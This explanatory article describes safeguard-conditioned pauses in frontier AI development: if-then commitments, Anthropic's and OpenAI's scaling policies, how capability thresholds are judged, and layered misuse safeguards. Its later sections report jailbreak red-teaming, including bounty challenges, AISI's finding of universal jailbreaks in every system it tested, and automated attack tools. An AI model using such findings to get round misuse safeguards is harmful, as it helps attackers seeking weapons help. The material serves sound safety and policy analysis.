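# Pausing frontier AI when required safeguards and security are missing

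## What a safeguard-conditioned pause is

A safeguard-conditioned pause is a halt in work on an artificial intelligence (AI) model that has reached a specified level of dangerous ability but whose developer lacks the protections required at that level. Work may resume once those protections are in place. Since 2023, several AI companies have included rules of this kind in their published safety policies, mostly to guard against biological weapons and cyberattacks.

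A safeguard-conditioned pause is narrower than a moratorium, which stops work for a set time or until further notice, whatever precautions a developer has taken. Under the conditional rule, a developer does not have to pause if it finishes its protections early enough or if its model has no dangerous abilities.

### Training, weights, release and internal use

The rule concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such a model consists largely of a huge collection of numbers, called the model weights, which developers set through training. Software runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights after each step so that the model does slightly better. Later rounds of training, which use less computing power, shape the model's behavior, including by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

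Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledged in its first safety policy (2023) that they could also almost certainly train away the model's refusals for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. These rules therefore cover theft of the weights as well as misuse by customers.

Release means giving people outside the company access to the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so it can still filter requests and close accounts. It can also publish the weights, but then it cannot take them back. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, such as to write software or run experiments, whether or not the model is later released. A company may use a model heavily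 well before any customer sees it, and a rule that stops only release does not restrict that use.

### The rule and its five parts

Holden Karnofsky described the rule, already known as an "if-then commitment", in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary to have them ready in time.

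Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. His rough threshold is a chance of success above about 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Y covers both use and storage. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy nor keep such a model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model has the full capability.

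Safeguards and security address different dangers. Some harm comes from people using the model, for example through a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Other harm can come just from storing the model's weights on a server that somebody can break into. Anthropic called these deployment risks and containment risks. It based its decisions about release and internal use on deployment risks, and its decisions about training on containment risks.

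A complete version of the rule has five parts: a capability threshold, a set of required protections, an adequacy test, the scope of the halt, and a resume condition. Karnofsky's short formula specifies only the threshold and the protections, leaving the rest to each developer or regulator. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified all five for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections one level above those the company had at the time.

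| Part | What it settles | Anthropic's 2023 version for ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Which ability triggers the rule | The model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of copying itself autonomously |
| Required protections | What the developer must have | Security that makes theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; strong measures against misuse |
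| Adequacy test | How anyone knows the protections are good enough | World-class experts spend dozens of hours per topic trying to get catastrophic help from the model, and fail |
| Scope of the halt | Which work stops | Training, if the security is missing; release and internal use, if the misuse measures are missing |
| Resume condition | When work may restart | For training, once Anthropic has defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place |

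The adequacy test in this list has a pass mark. Many companies promise to carry out red-teaming, in which people or other models try to defeat the protections. Anthropic also committed to keeping the model unreleased if the experts succeeded.

A rule that lacks one of these parts may still look like a commitment but settle very little. Karnofsky notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible protections but did not match them up, leaving the company to decide case by case which protections each level needed. Unless the required protections are fixed, an outsider cannot tell whether a halt is due.

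*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a slightly different list. It says every such policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits and evaluation together cover the capability threshold and the means of detecting it, and response covers the halt and the restart. Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps to the policy. It is not part of the rule's logic, but it strongly affects whether anyone should believe the developer will follow the rule.

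Karnofsky thinks the approach suits risks that come as a few discrete catastrophes, where prevention is feasible. It is hard to write a threshold for harms that build up over many smaller incidents, and he suggests watching for those and reacting.

### The rule as logic

Write C for the model's capability, T for the threshold, P for the protections in place, and R for the required protections. The rule is then:

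**Halt while C ≥ T and P < R.**

Work stops only when a model is dangerous and its protections are inadequate, so a harmless model with poor protections may go ahead, as may a dangerous model with good ones. The shortfall between P and R is the safeguard gap.

The same statement implies that a developer can proceed if C < T or P ≥ R. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set almost exactly these conditions. It allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model whose capabilities were far enough below the threshold. It also allowed this for a model that had passed the threshold, if the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model did not need stronger ones.

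The inequality signs are shorthand. Protections form a list, and P < R means that at least one required item is missing or has failed its test. This describes weight security fairly well because, as Karnofsky points out, one weak link can make overall security dramatically worse. R can also differ between activities. If training requires only weight security but release also requires misuse safeguards, a developer with good security and unreliable refusals may continue to train a model but may not release it.

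No one observes C directly, so developers estimate it from tests. Underestimating C can prevent a needed pause from starting, while overestimating it can cause an unnecessary one.

Such a halt is meant to end when P rises to meet R, but it can end in other ways. The developer may look again and conclude that its test was too sensitive and that C was below T all along. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, on condition that it wrote new tests and updated the policy before training continued. The threshold may also shift. Anthropic measured danger against what people could do without advanced AI, so better public defenses against a pathogen, for example, could move a model back below the threshold. It ruled out the argument that a model is acceptable because competitors already sell one just as dangerous. Finally, a developer that writes its own rule can lower R. Anthropic required its board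 to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This requirement makes hasty changes harder but doesn't guarantee that R will stay in place, because the company still controls the text.

### How long the pause lasts

The halt begins on the date the capability arrives and ends on the date the protections are ready. Its length is therefore:

**Pause = date protections are ready − date capability arrives, or zero if that is negative.**

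A hypothetical developer needs 18 months to complete its security work, and its model will cross the capability threshold in month 10. If the work starts in month 0, it ends in month 18 and the pause lasts 8 months. Starting 8 months earlier would avoid the pause, because the work would finish in month 10. Starting in month 4 would extend the pause to 12 months, and waiting until the model crosses the threshold would extend it to the full 18.

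In this example, each month of delay in starting the work adds a month to the pause, and each month of earlier work removes one, down to zero. The danger of the model determines what the developer must build, but the length of the pause depends on when the building began and how fast it goes.

Planning for this requires a forecast of AI capability, and such forecasts are poor. Suppose the same developer starts in month 0 but the capability arrives in month 6. The pause grows from 8 months to 12, even though the security work is on schedule. If the capability arrives in month 20, there is no pause. Safety margins also shift the date. Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to trigger somewhat below the level that worried it, so that it would not overshoot that level during a training run. If such a test triggers in month 8 instead of month 10, the pause lasts 10 months. The margin adds two months,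 which the developer could avoid by starting the security work earlier.

When a rule requires several protections, release must wait until the last one is ready. If the hypothetical developer finishes its misuse safeguards in month 12 and its weight security in month 18, it can't release the model until month 18, and finishing the misuse safeguards sooner wouldn't change that. A developer under such a rule would probably assign its people to whichever protection is expected to finish last.

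Karnofsky counts this kind of planning among the main benefits of the approach. A company that expects a dangerous capability by a certain date can work backward from that date and staff its security and misuse teams accordingly. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause if one proved necessary.

A safeguard-conditioned pause is hard to tell from a moratorium when nobody knows when the protections will be ready. If they need eighteen months of known engineering work, the pause has a foreseeable end. But for a model that could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so speed the development of such a model, METR thought that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, on no predictable schedule. A policy might then commit its developer to an indefinite pause, even though the condition for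 ending it is the same.

The calculation also covers only one threshold at a time. If a later model crosses a higher threshold with stricter requirements, the dates must be compared again. A newly discovered jailbreak may also weaken protections after work has resumed, pushing P back below R.

### Where the rule came from

The rule took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The group described a responsible scaling policy as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. It hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since they could agree on what to do if a test found dangerous capabilities without agreeing on whether it would. It also wrote that voluntary commitments would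 not be enough and could not replace regulation.

Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own account. It credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models grew faster than its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The policy itself explicitly committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment in that case. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy in a reply to the British government, published as *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

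Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had signed a set of voluntary commitments. The policy archive AGORA holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the extreme, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This differs slightly from Karnofsky's rule, which checks capability and protections separately. Under the Seoul text, companies make a single judgment about the risk that remains after protections, using thresholds they also set, which leaves more room for argument about whether a halt is due. Still, the pledge spread the idea well beyond the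 companies that first thought of it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

Anthropic withdrew its own pause commitment in February 2026, in a rewrite that Karnofsky led. OpenAI and Anthropic still delayed work over safeguards later that year. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

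## How a capability threshold is judged to be reached

It is hard to tell from test results whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, partly because developers write thresholds as descriptions rather than numbers. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets one for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Neither company specifies how much help is significant or meaningful. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is only a little more concrete. It applies when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists,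 and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of that number.

### Tests, experts and trials

The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can usually mark. One of the hardest biology benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. It covers practical laboratory problems, and expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent on it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that AI systems were mostly below expert level on biology benchmarks in early 2023 and had clearly passed it two years later. They think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk. A high score is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of what makes a weapon hard to build.

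Some tests are closer to real work. Developers give the model software tools and a long task, such as planning how to obtain a pathogen, and grade the result. They also hire biosecurity specialists to question the model for hours or days and report on how much it would help an attacker.

Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely because they compare people who have the model with people who do not. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Such trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for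 Meta's Llama 3.

Turning a good written plan into a weapon takes much more work. Skeptics argue that the main obstacles are hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which text-based trials barely test. Ho and Berg think laboratory trials would help, but they may overstate the model's effect if they supply the laboratory, or understate what determined people could do over many months if they are short.

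A poor result may also mean that elicitation was weak, so the test didn't draw out the model's full ability. To avoid this, testers use a version trained without refusals, give it search and specialist software, let it reason for longer, and rewrite their prompts after studying its failures. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 from different points in training and gave its decision-makers every version's scores. OpenAI treats even a thorough test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may later find better techniques. Scores can also be too high, for example when a model that can browse the web looks up the answer to a question meant to test its reasoning.

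### Three standards of proof

Test results are usually consistent with a range of capability levels, so a developer needs a rule for when that range is wide. The developer can wait for proof that the model has reached the threshold before requiring protections, require them unless it can prove that the model has not reached it, or require them at a set distance below the threshold.

| Standard | Protections are required when | More likely error |
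|---|---|---|
| Showing the capability | Tests establish that the model has reached the threshold | Leaving a dangerous model unprotected |
| Failing to rule it out | Tests cannot establish that the model is below the threshold | Restricting a harmless model |
| Acting early | The model may be within a set margin of the threshold | Restricting a harmless model, more often and sooner |

Suppose a threshold is at 100 on some scale, and tests put a model between 80 and 110. A developer that requires protections only after proof that the model has reached the threshold could go ahead without them. A developer that must first rule the capability out would need them, because the model could be above 100. If better tests narrow the range to between 80 and 95, neither standard requires the protections. A developer with a safety margin of 10 would still need them, since the model could be above 90.

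The choice of standard also determines whether a developer benefits from poor testing. If protections are required only once the developer has shown that the capability is present, weak tests allow it to proceed without them, which adds to any motive to under-test. A developer that has to rule the capability out must still build the protections if its tests are too weak to do so.

Anthropic sorts its tests similarly. A model that does badly on a "rule-out" test is safely below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and is much harder to build and run because it typically involves human trials. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests, so they could more easily show that a model was below a threshold than that it had crossed one.

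### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and for the first time applied its ASL-3 protections to a model. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but biology decided the matter. Anthropic published these results for the tests relevant to ASL-3:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
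| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% (best of five attempts) |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% (within five attempts) |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| General laboratory benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three |
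| Evading DNA-order screening | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | Not achieved |
| Questioning by experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps, but critical errors remained |

The results were mixed. In the uplift trial, people using Opus 4 scored an average of 63 percent, about 2.5 times the control group's 25 percent. That ratio was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out. The ratio was also imprecise because the trial had so few participants. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on each average, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6. Every plan contained critical failures, but Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one virology task.

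Ho and Berg point out that the threshold of five times the control group's 25 percent score is 125 percent, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100 percent. It had also not published the grading rubric, so outsiders could not check what a given ratio meant.

Anthropic therefore had to weigh the tests against one another. It did the same for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55 percent and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, within the range that Anthropic's rules set for further evaluation. Based on all its evidence, including a much lower uplift of 1.70 times, the company concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. An internal team tested both models, another team criticized its report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

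Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives several reasons for activating the protections anyway. Assessments take longer as models approach a threshold, and this one was unfinished. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also shown some improvement on weapons-related tasks. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed this was necessary, so that the measures would be ready in time and the company could start learning from their faults.

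Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but its rules left it little choice. Anthropic explained at the time that the rules also required the higher protections for a model it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic backed them up with slower checks on past conversations, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and a search for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It could exempt vetted organizations that needed the blocked material for legitimate research. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and limits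 on outgoing data made such large files harder to copy unnoticed.

Anthropic could have removed these protections if later tests had shown that Opus 4 did not need them. More than a year later, in July 2026, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a successor, Claude Opus 5, which it treats as able to help produce known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones.

### OpenAI's precaution in biology

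OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT agent were no more decisive than Anthropic's. The system beat OpenAI's earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory procedures but scored below the median expert. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, where even much older models had beaten the human average. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Seven outside experts who each spent three to five hours with the system thought it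 would substantially help graduate students and other trained people. They thought beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgment, and that the system's mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months.

OpenAI argued from the trend across its models. Earlier ones had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could add up to crossing the threshold even if none looked important alone. Comparing each model only with the last one can miss this cumulative change. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.

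OpenAI had more discretion than Anthropic. Under its framework, automated tests have preset "indicative thresholds", but the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and can order deeper studies. The framework does not require OpenAI to treat a model as High just because the company cannot prove otherwise. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the document gives no details of the capability tests, so an outsider cannot predict which results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High.

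### From fixed tests to a general argument

Anthropic originally tried to leave less to judgment. Its 2023 policy called for tests specified in advance and set the safety margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with an affirmative case, an argument from all the evidence that a model is far enough below the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how much further progress would improve the model, because the science was not mature enough to justify a precise buffer.

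The new approach is stricter in one respect, because even if a model passes every existing test, the developer must now address the possibility that it has dangerous abilities nobody has tested for. But the approach is harder to enforce, because people can no longer just compare a score with a published limit. Someone has to judge the developer's argument, and in this case the company's own executives did. By July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it could not say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

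The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more. In 2025 Anthropic had two levels, one for a model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for "dramatic acceleration" in AI scaling. After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is running, or is expected to run, at twice its previous fastest sustained rate, research automation is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if capabilities measured in effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth a year, which is two years' growth at the old rate.

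The July revision settled a troublesome case, in which progress would be threefold a year without AI tools but remains at its usual ninefold with them. Under the new text, this case does not meet the threshold, even though AI is making a very large difference, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. This comparison differs from the one in biology, where the company asks what people could do without advanced AI. The threshold is also higher than in 2025, when the ability to replace one entry-level researcher was enough to trigger requirements. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible.

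According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so the company is noticeably less confident in its "low" rating for that risk.

### Precaution and readiness

In both 2025 cases, the developers had most of their misuse safeguards ready before they decided a model needed them. Anthropic had been preparing since Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year, and its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reported that early versions were already running on o3, which OpenAI rated below High. A month before ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI's head of safety systems said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

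Because the safeguards were already built, OpenAI could, when in doubt, treat a model as dangerous without a long delay, although this used some computing power and wrongly blocked some requests. It is less clear whether OpenAI's security for its model weights was also ready. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the company did not say whether it had put its High security controls in place.

The companies were not necessarily cautious only because caution required little of them. Both had forecast the problem and built safeguards early, as the rule is meant to encourage, and the forecasts were themselves a precaution. A better test is a model that might be dangerous when its protections are far from ready. The clearest example is Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded that Critical ability could not be ruled out, and OpenAI then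 delayed part of its work on the model. This case shows that precaution is not confined to models whose protections are nearly finished, but one case cannot show that it is common elsewhere.

Automated research may be a harder test than biology. Anthropic thinks a model at that threshold would need security against thieves backed by leading states, and it is still planning exploratory research into how to achieve this. It treats the threshold as met only "if we determine" that the model can replace its researchers or that progress has dramatically accelerated. In biology, where its protections were ready, Anthropic treated the threshold as met while still in doubt about whether the model had reached it.

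## Misuse protections and the tests they must pass

Once a developer treats a model as having reached a capability threshold, it must show that its misuse safeguards are good enough for release. Developers build these safeguards in layers so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes layers meant mainly to stop people without expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that produces one harmful answer would not help them much. They would need a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a subject, and the answers would have to stay accurate and detailed.

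### Five layers

The innermost layer is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This stops people who simply ask but is much less effective against jailbreaks. When Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 rules, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". A developer can also make refusals depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

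The next protection is a set of classifiers that can cut off an answer partway through. They block many jailbreaks that defeat the model's training, but only on subjects they were trained to recognize. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked everything in a sample from its own bioweapons uplift trial. They blocked 72.3 percent of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6 percent of WMDP, another public set of weapons-related questions. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything in the public sets, which leave out the most hazardous material.

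Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders often want the same help. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, into four groups. It blocks "prohibited" uses such as ransomware and allows benign ones such as fixing known flaws. The two groups in between are dual-use. The riskier one includes penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic blocks this group too, because the legitimacy of such work depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. It also blocks a large share of the less risky group as a safety margin, which means it also refuses some harmless work.

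Access tiers reduce that drawback by giving vetted users a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic manually checks an organization's legitimacy and information security before exempting it from the classifiers. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Tiers keep the most dangerous help away from anonymous customers, but they fail if an attacker passes the vetting or steals a trusted customer's credentials.

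Misuse protections can also fail when nobody monitors an exemption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking and logging for contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Testing the classifiers would not have revealed the problem, because they were not running for these contractors.

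Account monitoring examines conversations after they happen. Because no user is waiting for a reply, the developer can use larger and slower models than it could in real time, and can look for patterns across many conversations or accounts. This helps detect cyberattacks, which may consist of many requests that each look ordinary. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic judged that AI's help in writing software exploits was less dangerous than its help in carrying out all the stages of an attack faster and with fewer resources. Monitoring can lead to a ban, but usually too late to stop someone who needs only one or two answers.

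The last layer is rapid repair. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, although a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix. In one experiment, Anthropic split about 16,000 attack prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but the share of hard, legitimate biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. A developer cannot repair a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret, and it cannot repair any jailbreak once it has published the model's weights.

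### How policies phrase the requirement

Anthropic's July 2026 policy lists the controls Anthropic will use in one column and the result it recommends the whole industry achieve in another. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", access controls for exempted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

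OpenAI also used an outcome standard when it cleared Astra for release, concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended critical systems, but it did not quantify either phrase.

Outsiders can check a list of required measures, such as a bug bounty, more easily than an outcome standard, but a company can have every item on the list and still have weak protection. An outcome standard addresses the actual danger, but someone has to interpret it, and so far that has mostly been the developer. Anthropic's 2025 rules required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company took this to mean significantly obstructing the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the rule as covering every path or demanding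 perfect safeguards, and argued that the burdens of such strictness would outweigh the benefits.

### How hard the protections are to break

The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a trial in which 405 invited people attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the trial's questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

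Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts one winning entry as a fully universal jailbreak and one as borderline. The other two combined several separate jailbreaks.

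On seven of the eight questions, the winning answers were on average less detailed than an unprotected model's. This gap may overstate how much the safeguards degraded the answers, because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Opus 4 were smaller than the tested ones and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four later systems. It counted a jailbreak as serious if the jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

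| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Customer requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

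The large drop in cost matters for a pause because a developer is more likely to have protections ready if it can afford to run them on all its traffic. The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

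In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the production version, no one found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. That result depends partly on who the attackers were. Participants in the bounty program had also failed to find such a jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several leading companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But it found universal jailbreaks in every system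 it tested, and the answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Protection also varied by company and subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, an AISI researcher said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours. The same model could be much weaker on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes good protection mainly to the effort a company puts in.

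All these results measure human effort, and automation is making that measure less useful. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October, Anthropic reported that it had compared its own automated red-teaming system with the people who entered its bug bounties from April to September. Both faced the same eight biology questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

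This helps Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do. But a safeguard's record against human testers may be a poor guide to how it would fare against someone with a similar tool. How much this matters depends largely on whether outsiders could build one. Anthropic has the advantages of knowing its own classifiers well and not having to worry about being banned.

### What a refusal rate tells us

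OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, a drop of almost four-fifths.

Suppose that an attacker tries ten times, that each try has the same independent chance of success, and that refusal is the only protection. The chance that at least one try succeeds is:

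**1 − (refusal rate)¹⁰**

Astra refuses 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would still probably succeed at least once. The chance is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. For Sol, which refuses 59 percent of attempts, it is 1 − 0.59¹⁰, or more than 99 percent. To keep the chance below 5 percent, a model would have to refuse about 99.5 percent of attempts over ten tries and about 99.995 percent over a thousand.

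Neither assumption holds in practice. Tries are not independent, because the 91.5 percent is an average over different attacks, some of which may work nearly every time and others never. If an attack never works, repeating it ten times achieves nothing, and the calculation overstates the danger. But attackers learn from failure and share what works, so their later tries may succeed more often than their first. A new attack may also succeed more often than the known ones, which OpenAI retests to check that its fixes still hold.

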